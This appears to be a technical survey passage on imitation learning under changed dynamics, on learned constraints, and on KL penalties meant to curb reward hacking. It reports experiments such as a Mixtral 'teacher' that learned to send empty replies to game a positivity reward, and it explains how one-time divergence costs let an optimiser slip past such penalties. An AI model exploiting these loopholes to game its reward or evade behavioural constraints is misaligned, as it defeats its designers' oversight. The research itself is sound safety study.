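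Ordinary task inference picks the $z$ with the lowest average imitation error on the demonstrations. The simpler robust version, RBFM-Light, lets an opponent move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the demonstrated state with the largest error. Suppose there are ten equally common states, and the learner's error is 0.1 in nine of them and 1 in the other. The ordinary average is 0.19. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the opponent raises the worst state's share from 10% to 30%, and the average becomes $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.37$. The experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.8$, which would raise that share to 90% and the average to 0.91, so the method mostly minimises the largest error in any demonstrated state.

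RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation from BE-DROIL, so the opponent can choose only state distributions that the demonstrator's policy could produce. Both versions used four demonstrated runs per task and a model pretrained on about a million exploratory transitions from the original dynamics. The tests covered twelve tasks, and each result is an average over five random seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

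| Simulated robot | Tasks | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Stand, walk, run, flip | Gravity +35%, body mass +100%, joint friction of 30 N·m |
| Quadruped | Stand, walk, run, jump | Sideways gravity of 7.5 m/s², much softer ground, motor commands limited to 30% of their range |
| Cheetah | Walk and run, forwards and backwards | Motor strength −30%, joint friction of 25 N·m, joint movement limited to 60% of its range |

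RBFM-Heavy usually had the highest return, followed by RBFM-Light and then ordinary task inference, and the gaps widened as the changes grew. Moderate added friction in the Cheetah's joints reduced ordinary inference's return to near zero, while the Cheetah could still run with RBFM-Heavy. Every method failed when the Quadruped's motor commands were cut beyond a certain point, because no choice of $z$ could supply the missing force.

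After 14 hours of pretraining the shared model, finding $z$ took five minutes for RBFM-Light and ten for RBFM-Heavy. DRBC needed 5 hours 23 minutes per task and BE-DROIL 6 hours 10 minutes. Both RBFM versions also beat these single-task methods on a Walker with extra mass. With 100,000 exploratory transitions for pretraining, no method was consistently better than the others, and a clear ranking emerged only at a million.

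Several choices favoured the new methods. A pretrained behaviour foundation model supplied the demonstrations, so the demonstrator was the same kind of model as the learner. A demonstrator whose policy lies outside the pretrained family would be a harder test. Agrawal and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ based on performance under changed dynamics, and they limited some changes to a range in which the robot could still move. They also measured return, which reflects falls only through lost reward.

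### Inferring a reward and planning again

All these methods give the learner a policy to copy. A learner could instead infer the demonstrator's reward under the original dynamics, then use that reward to plan a new policy under the new dynamics. At the junction, a learner that knew about the ice would infer that the demonstrator wanted to reach the car park, and would never choose the ditch on a dry road.

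This works only if the inferred reward also leads to the right choices under the new dynamics. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, each state's $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel except at the start. The change shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so comparing policies under the dynamics $P$ cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$. Because the formula contains $P$, however, the terms no longer cancel when the dynamics change.

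Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is −1 for each step on the landing and 0 for the detour and the shortcut. The robot can also move *carefully* along the corridor, which reduces its reward by 0.1 per step but prevents slips. Setting $\Phi$ to −1 on the landing and 0 in the corridor gives an altered reward of −0.9 for taking the shortcut and 0 for being on the landing, with the same 0.1 reduction for careful movement. On a dry floor, every policy has the same return under both rewards, and the shortcut policy's return is −4.74.

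| Policy on the wet floor | Return under the true reward | Return under the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detour | −1.53 | 0 |
| Careful movement | −1 | −1 |

The altered reward penalises the decision to go to the landing, not being there, so a robot that slips onto it incurs no penalty. A robot that plans with this reward takes the ordinary detour and loses 0.53 compared with careful movement.

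Viano and colleagues restrict the reward to a function of the state. This excludes the altered reward here, but it also leaves no way to express a penalty for careful movement. Demonstrations under different dynamics are more informative. If the demonstrator moves carefully on a wet floor, the altered reward can't explain it, because the ordinary detour would be better under that reward.

### Constraints that mark the point of no return

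Learned constraints have a similar problem. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that inverse constraint learning finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the states that count as failures, such as a car touching a tree. A car speeding towards a tree one metre away hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Control engineers call the set of such states, together with the failures, the backward reachable tube.

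They argue that a demonstrator who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is certain. Forbidding only the failures therefore allows the same safe policies as forbidding the whole tube of such states, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations alone which of the two the demonstrator meant to avoid.

They then prove that an idealised learner picks the tube. The learner starts with no constraint and acts with some randomness, so it visits every state. The demonstrator also acts with some randomness and visits every state from which failure is avoidable. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

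$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\text{learner's frequency in } s}{\text{demonstrator's frequency in } s}$$

This score is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes, which is the tube.

The assumption about the demonstrator is strong, because a careful driver doesn't approach trees at random speeds until the last moment when braking can still help. With such a driver, the learner also forbids safe states that the driver never visits, although Qadri and colleagues note that recordings of many tasks reduce this problem. The tube is therefore the best result this kind of learning can achieve.

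Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1 while a disturbance pushed it. An agile version could change speed and direction about twice as fast as a sluggish one. For each car, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and learned a constraint with Kim, Swamy and colleagues' multi-task game. They also computed the true tube on a grid of eight million states. The learned constraint resembled the tube for both cars and was larger for the sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

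For the agile car, the tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. They suggest that earlier researchers did not notice the difference because many of the usual test systems can stop or turn almost instantly.

### A dry-road limit on a wet road

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. On a dry road with $b = 5$ m/s², a car at 10 m/s stops in 10 m. On a wet road with $b = 2.5$ m/s², it needs 20 m.

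Suppose a learner sees enough demonstrations on the dry road to recover the tube exactly. It learns that the distance to the obstacle must be at least $v^2/10$, but the correct limit on the wet road is $v^2/5$. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, a car on the wet road satisfies the learned constraint, but it will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

The consequences depend on how the car uses the constraint. A simple monitor that checks the current state and brakes at the limit will begin 10 m away, and the car will hit the obstacle at 7.1 m/s. A planner that knows the wet-road braking rate can do better. It must keep the distance above $v^2/10$ at every moment while slowing down at only 2.5 m/s². If it starts braking at distance $d$ and speed $v$, then after $x$ metres this requires

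$$d - x \;\ge\; \frac{v^2 - 5x}{10}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{10} + \frac{x}{2}$$

The condition is strictest at the end of the braking distance, $x = v^2/5$, where it requires $d \ge v^2/5$. The planner recovers the wet-road limit from the dry-road limit.

| Constraint learned on | Car drives on | Use of the constraint | Starts braking at | Result at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
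| Dry road | Wet road | Brake on reaching the limit | 10 m | Hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s |
| Dry road | Wet road | Plan with dry-road braking | 10 m | Hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s |
| Dry road | Wet road | Plan with wet-road braking | 20 m | Stops just in time |
| Wet road | Dry road | Any of these | 20 m | Slows down twice as early as necessary |

Qadri and colleagues study only planners that know the new dynamics. They conclude that a constraint learned from an extremely agile vehicle doesn't make a less agile one too cautious, because it covers only the obstacle, but that a constraint from a sluggish vehicle does make an agile one too cautious. They also expect excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one. The braking example contradicts this, for a reason that applies beyond the example. Whenever the sluggish vehicle can still avoid failure,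 it can do so without entering its own tube. If the moderately agile vehicle's tube lies inside the sluggish vehicle's, as Qadri and colleagues assume, the transferred constraint doesn't restrict the sluggish vehicle any further.

Ideally, a designer would recover the obstacle itself and let each vehicle compute its own limit. Qadri and colleagues propose learning one constraint for each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the dry and wet roads, this gives the dry-road limit, which is still 10 m too large at 10 m/s. The overlap gets close to the obstacle only if at least one vehicle is very agile, or if the vehicles have different strengths, such as good brakes in one and sharp steering in another. But if any one of the learned constraints misses a real hazard, the overlap misses it too.

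They also suggest learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the constraint can depend on distance but not on speed, a demonstrator who sometimes creeps up to the obstacle shows that short distances are allowed. The learned constraint then excludes only the obstacle itself, and it transfers to any car. However, it doesn't rule out approaching the obstacle too fast to stop, so the planner has to calculate the stopping distance from the car's actual braking ability.

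### Inferring a constraint with the wrong model

The learner can also have the wrong dynamics while inferring the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator always takes the detour on a wet floor and slips onto the landing one time in five, which gives a landing total of 1.53. A learner that models the floor as dry has to treat these visits as deliberate. If it looks for strictly forbidden states, it classifies the landing as allowed after even one slip. If it uses the demonstrator's total cost as a limit, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues' game does, it accepts a landing total of 1.53.

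If the robot is given the errand that rewards each step on the landing, and the floor is actually dry, it can take the shortcut on one in five of its steps in the corridor, reach a total of exactly 1.53, and still satisfy the learned limit. That limit allows for the demonstrator's accidents, and the robot uses the allowance on purpose, as the vehicle at the junction did when it drove into the ditch.

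An opponent can correct this in the same way. If the opponent forces the shortcut on one corridor step in five during training, a learner that always chooses the detour already has a landing total of 1.53, which leaves no room under the limit for deliberate visits. But the opponent must choose the action that raises the cost, not the one that lowers the reward. On this errand, an opponent that lowered the reward would keep the robot off the landing, and the learner could again use up the whole allowance with deliberate visits.

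## Keeping a reward-trained policy close to demonstrated behaviour

A designer who already has a reward can use demonstrations to guard against its errors. Rewards are usually slightly wrong, and an agent that optimises one hard enough often finds behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. To prevent this, the designer first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, usually by behaviour cloning, and then trains a second policy on the reward minus a penalty for departing from the first.

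### The penalty and its solution

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the imitation policy, the divergence in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, subtract it from the reward at every step:

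$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The number $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward.

For a single choice $y$ with reward $R(y)$, such as a complete answer to a question, the best policy has a simple form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, describe as well known:

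$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $R(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi^*$. In tasks with many steps the same formula holds in each state, with $R$ replaced by the best penalised return that can follow the action.

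Suppose the delivery robot's clone takes the detour with probability 0.999 and the shortcut with probability 0.001. With the penalty, the robot becomes as likely to take the shortcut as the detour once the shortcut's reward is higher by $\beta\ln 999$, or about $6.9\beta$. Enough extra reward can make any action likely in this way, unless the clone gives that action zero probability, in which case no reward can make the robot take it.

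In a state missing from the demonstrations, $\pi_0$ is whatever the imitation policy happens to predict, and the penalty still pulls the agent towards that prediction.

### An imitation policy that is too certain

For continuous actions, designers often use a network that outputs a mean $\mu_0(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0(s)$. If the agent's policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence for one action dimension is

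$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

A difference of 0.3 between the means contributes 4.5 nats when $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, but 450 when $\sigma_0 = 0.01$.

Rudner and colleagues found that $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation of the policy fitted to the demonstrations, shrinks towards zero away from the demonstrations. Training rewards the network only for fitting the recorded actions, so nothing makes it less certain elsewhere. When $\sigma_0$ is close to zero, the agent incurs a huge penalty for departing from an arbitrary prediction. The gradient used to train the agent grows with $1/\sigma_0^2$ and can destabilise training.

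To isolate this effect, they fixed a mean that achieved 60% of the best performance on simulated robots and varied only the variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded and returns dropped. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy is to use a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing each new state with all the recorded ones. If $k$ measures the similarity between states and $S$ is the set of recorded states, its variance is

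$$\sigma_0^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,S)\,k(S,S)^{-1}\,k(S,s)$$

With one recorded state and similarity $e^{-d^2/2}$ at distance $d$, the variance is 0 at that state, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

A 2022 paper tested the remedy on a simulated hand that opens a door, giving every version the same mean and changing only the variance. With the Gaussian process, the hand succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts. With the alternatives, including ensembles of networks, it succeeded in at most 20% and later got worse. All the alternatives had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which prevents the worst numerical problems but doesn't make the variance rise with distance from the data. The main drawback of the Gaussian process was its computing time. With 15,000 recorded steps, one stage of training on the HalfCheetah robot took 47 seconds instead of 12.

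Rudner and colleagues wanted to use demonstrations to speed up learning, and their remedy does this well. As a safety measure it has a drawback, because the penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour weakens in states the demonstrator never visited. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, the same difference of 0.3 between the means adds only 0.045 nats to the penalty, so a robot at the top of a staircase that was missing from the demonstrations would be almost free to follow its reward.

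### An imitator that cannot rule anything out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an ideal imitator has the same drawback. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the record. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and every extra bit of length halves its prior probability.

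Suppose no fire alarm rang during the delivery robot's demonstrations. Every hypothesis about the demonstrator then has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until an alarm rings and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. No amount of alarm-free data can distinguish the two. If the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. With ten extra bits, the imitator must assign a probability of about one in a thousand to behaviour the demonstrator would never show.

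After an alarm, an agent can follow the twin with a total penalty of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats, which is 6.9 nats when $\Delta$ is ten bits. The table shows how the penalty accumulates when the twin has a weight of 0.001 and the ordinary hypotheses give each strange action a probability of 1%.

| Strange action | Cost in nats | Weight of the twin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.51 | 9% |
| Second | 2.30 | 91% |
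| Third | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| Fourth | 0.001 | More than 99.99% |

Each strange action is evidence for the twin, so the imitator soon predicts more strange actions, and further ones add almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty stays at 6.9 nats however long the run lasts.

The same arithmetic applies to a single irreversible action. Taking an action that has probability 0.001 under the reference policy adds $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats to the divergence, or 0.0069 per step over a run of 1,000 steps. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, taking it improves the penalised objective if it raises the reward by more than 0.0069 per step. A designer who monitors the average divergence would hardly notice the change.

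Good training does not prevent this, because it makes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small. If the demonstrator never takes an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, that divergence is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, $\Delta$ is the combined length of programs that compute the reward, recognise the new event and set a target for performance, plus a constant for the search procedure. Ten bits is therefore far too few for a real case. A thousand bits would mean up to 693 nats, which a strict limit on the total would exclude. But the bound doesn't grow with the length of the run, and 693 nats over a million steps is only 0.0007 per step. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have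 not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Limiting the total change in probability would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. A 1% limit on the total change would let the robot take a forbidden action 1% of the time even if the imitation were perfect, whereas giving that action any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

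### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was the positivity of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unmodified copy of Mixtral served as the imitation policy. The researchers set a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from this policy in each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text). They limited the total because an ordinary penalty per token either stopped the agent from learning or became too small to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy.

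With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, and later ones used little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it sent empty replies less reliably.

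Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the conversations and preferred the untouched model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat teacher gave empty replies about as often as in the shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

If a policy always behaves in some way and its KL divergence from the imitation policy is 10 nats, the imitation policy must give that behaviour a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,026 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is a plausible guess, but they did not check the training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple to describe,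 which the theorem requires. It does show that an optimiser can move a real imitator into a simple, unwanted pattern with a one-time increase in KL divergence.

### Counting only what every plausible demonstrator would do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities with a minimum. The imitator keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it.

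| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 30% | 15% | 0 |

If the second hypothesis is true, the demonstrator never takes the shortcut. An agent kept close to the average can still take it with a budget of $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats, but an agent kept close to the minimum can't take it with any finite budget. The minimum probabilities sum to only 70%, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining 30% probability.

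As long as the true demonstrator is among the retained hypotheses, the minimum of their probabilities is never above the demonstrator's probability. A divergence budget measured against that minimum is therefore at least as strict as one measured against the demonstrator. To keep the true hypothesis with 95% probability, the designer must set the threshold for dropping hypotheses below 5% of the true hypothesis's prior weight, which nobody knows. It is also not known how to compute the method for a realistic imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a hypothesis that matters.

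### Penalising where the agent goes

Even with a perfect imitation policy, a penalty on actions can miss a small change in actions that leads to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

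One of their proofs uses a four-state example, retold here with rooms and a discount of 0.99. A robot trains on a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one. It spends three quarters of its time in two rooms where its policy makes no difference and the two rewards agree. It spends the rest either in a corridor, where the true reward is 1, or in a basement it can't leave, where the true reward is −1. The proxy swaps these two values. Under the original policy, the two rewards have a correlation $r$ of 0.5. A new policy doubles the chance of going down to the basement.

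| | Original policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the corridor at each step | 1% | 2% |
| Share of time in the corridor | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of time in the basement | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Average proxy reward | 0 | 0.083 |
| Average true reward | 0 | −0.083 |
| Average KL divergence of actions | 0 | 0.0003 |
| $\chi^2$ divergence of occupancies | 0 | 0.028 |

A penalty on actions would need a $\beta$ of about 250 to make the new policy unattractive. It would need about 2,600 if the discount were 0.999 and the chance of leaving doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any scale fixed in advance for such a penalty, there is a task in which the penalty permits a loss of true reward.

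They penalise the occupancies instead. With $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ for the two policies' occupancies, scaled to sum to 1, the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\Big)$$

This is the average of a coverage ratio, minus 1. If the proxy $\tilde r$ has standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ under the original policy, the agent maximises

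$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi) - \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}$$

where $J$ now means the average reward per step. The new policy scores $0.083 - 0.145 = -0.062$, while the original scores 0, so the agent rejects the change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy that scores higher than the original also has a higher true reward. The guarantee requires a lower bound on the correlation, which is hard to obtain for an unknown reward. In some tasks no policy passes the test, even though a better one exists.

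The occupancy penalty also treats undemonstrated states differently. If the original policy never visits a state, any visit by the agent makes the divergence infinite, so the agent must avoid that state. If the original policy never visits the landing but a wet floor makes some slips onto it unavoidable, every policy has an infinite penalty, and the method can't rank them.

In practice, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the original policy, much as in adversarial imitation, and its output estimates the ratio. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on four simulated tasks. The entries are median true rewards over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

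| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the penalty on actions barely improved on the original policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, as it did in Viano and colleagues' tests.

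For a language model that gives a single answer, the KL divergence is the same whether it compares actions or occupancies. This also holds when each token counts as an action, because the text so far contains every earlier choice. Comparing occupancies instead of actions would therefore not have stopped the silent teacher, but replacing KL with $\chi^2$ might have. If the agent always takes an action that has probability 0.001 under the reference policy, the $\chi^2$ divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats.

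*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) is a follow-up that plans for the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This is max-min planning again, but the correlation defines the set of rewards instead of the demonstrator's optimality. It also leads to an occupancy penalty, with a tighter bound on the loss of true reward. In the corridor example, the new policy's true reward is 0.083 lower. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem bounds this loss at 0.125, and the newer theorem bounds it at 0.085. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one in all five environments they tested.

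### Whether language models still train with the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. Training methods published since then no longer support such a general claim. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) removed the penalty entirely, explaining that the policy moved far from the reference model anyway, so the penalty did not justify keeping a second model in memory to compute it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a small project with two graphics processors, dropped the penalty for lack of memory.

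Others keep the penalty in a weaker form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Code that keeps the penalty may not apply it as written. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common way of estimating the penalty gives a biased gradient, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference policy, which loosens the tie to the original. If each stage reaches its optimum under the same reward, it multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to normalisation. After $k$ stages the policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{kR/\beta}$, the same as after one stage with $\beta$ divided by $k$. With two actions, one that started at probability 0.001 needs a reward advantage of $6.9\beta$ to become as likely as the other after one stage,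 but only $0.69\beta$ after ten.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training without an explicit penalty for departing from the starting policy usually stays close to it anyway, because training begins there and rarely runs to convergence. Magistral, however, reports large departures even with the penalty. If a policy stays close only because training stopped early, nothing limits how far further training could move it.

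## Recognising undemonstrated states and asking for more demonstrations

In a state that the demonstrations don't cover, the imitation policy's action is a guess, so penalising the agent for departing from it favours that guess. If the demonstrator is still available, the designer can instead ask what to do there. For this to work, the agent has to reach such states, or at least recognise them, and somebody has to answer in time for the agent to use the answer.

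### DAgger

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011 to collect the demonstrator's actions in the states the learner reaches:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
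5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

To see where the linear bound $uT\varepsilon$ mentioned earlier comes from, start with a run that the demonstrator controls throughout, and hand the learner one more step at a time from the beginning. Handing over step $t$ makes a difference only if the learner errs there. The demonstrator then takes over again, so the error adds at most $u$ to the total cost. If the learner errs at step $t$ with probability $e_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of these probabilities, then

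$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,e_t \;=\; uT\varepsilon$$

The learner controlled all the earlier steps, so $\varepsilon$ is its error rate on its own states.

DAgger makes $\varepsilon$ small because each round tests a policy on states that the policy itself generated. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest error rate that any single policy in the class could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds combined. For a suitable loss function, the policies' average error rate on their own states exceeds $\varepsilon_N$ by an amount that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. At least one policy is no worse than the average, so after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon_N = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, the first term is 3, while cloning's quadratic bound for the same error rate is 100.

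The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable, because a permanent mistake can make $u$ as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ may also be higher than cloning's, because the same policy has to handle recoveries as well as ordinary behaviour.

In 2011, Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human demonstrator. Extra laps by the demonstrator did not improve the clone, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator in that game always jumped from further away, so the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle at close range. With DAgger, the policy learned this by getting stuck and receiving corrections.

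The method is risky because the learner has to get into trouble before anyone can correct it. The racing game put the kart back in the centre whenever it fell off the track, but nobody can undo a delivery robot's fall down a staircase. Ross and colleagues allow the demonstrator to choose some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that falls from round to round. If it halves each time, the demonstrator chooses half the actions in the second round but only 0.2% in the tenth. This avoids some early accidents, but the guarantee requires the probability to approach zero, so the learner must eventually run almost alone.

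### Corrections for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole history of the task, because the model reads all its earlier actions before choosing the next one. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two student models drifted from the model they had learned to imitate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 50 times on each of ten software problems. At every turn they converted the history into a vector of 4,096 numbers, fitted normal distributions to groups of ten such vectors, and computed the Fréchet distance between the student's distributions and the demonstrator's. In one dimension, the square of this distance is

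$$(m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Ten vectors are far too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, so the numbers mean little by themselves. But the distance between random subsets of the demonstrator's own runs stayed very low, which suggests that the drift is real. A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because a harmless difference at turn 5 is still part of the history at turn 40.

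Lauffer and colleagues address this problem by adapting DAgger. The student starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the demonstrator takes over and continues to the end. The demonstrator receives the history in its own format and is not told that another model produced it. They keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, discard those with obvious loops, such as the same action three times in a row, and train the student only on the demonstrator's turns. DAgger itself would collect a single demonstrator action at each turn, which no test could check. Because of this change, DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

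Students with 32 billion parameters were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The starting student had already trained on 2,000 of the demonstrator's runs.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrator runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrator runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrator runs | 40.0% |
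| Corrected runs, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without removing loops | 36.4% |

The model trained on the best mix solved 20 more of the 500 problems than the one trained on the demonstrator's runs alone. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the advantage is plausible but not certain. An earlier model of the same size, SWE-smith-LM-32B, had a published score of 40.2%, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4%. Training on the student's own turns removed nearly all the benefit, even though every run had succeeded.

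Mistakes do little harm in this setting because the student works in an isolated copy of the code. The test filter also limits what the student can learn about safety. It keeps only runs that the demonstrator could still rescue, so the training data excludes irreparable mistakes.

### Detecting an unfamiliar state

DAgger consults the demonstrator about every state. An agent that asks only when necessary needs a way to recognise states the demonstrations do not cover.

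One common signal that a state was not demonstrated is disagreement between several networks trained on the same demonstrations. EnsembleDAgger, a variant of DAgger, uses this disagreement to decide when the demonstrator should take over. Running several networks takes time, which matters on a moving robot. A more serious problem is that networks trained on the same demonstrations can all output the same wrong action.

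Another approach estimates the region of states that the demonstrations occupy. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the recorded states. Its score $g(s)$ is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. When the score falls close to zero, a recovery policy tries small movements and follows those that raise it, or stops the robot if none does. On a surgical robot tracing a line on moving gauze, the recovery policy reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 12% and raised completed runs from 24% to 52%. The robot halted in the remaining 36%. Halting was safe because the robot comes to rest after every step, as the method assumes. A car on a motorway does not meet this assumption.

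Such a boundary can also exclude states that the demonstrator always visits. If every run has 100 steps and starts at a charging dock, the dock makes up only 1% of the data, and a boundary that encloses 95% of the data may leave the dock out. Lee and colleagues therefore fit a separate boundary for each time step. This works well if the demonstrations keep the same timing, but otherwise it can multiply the data needed by the number of steps.

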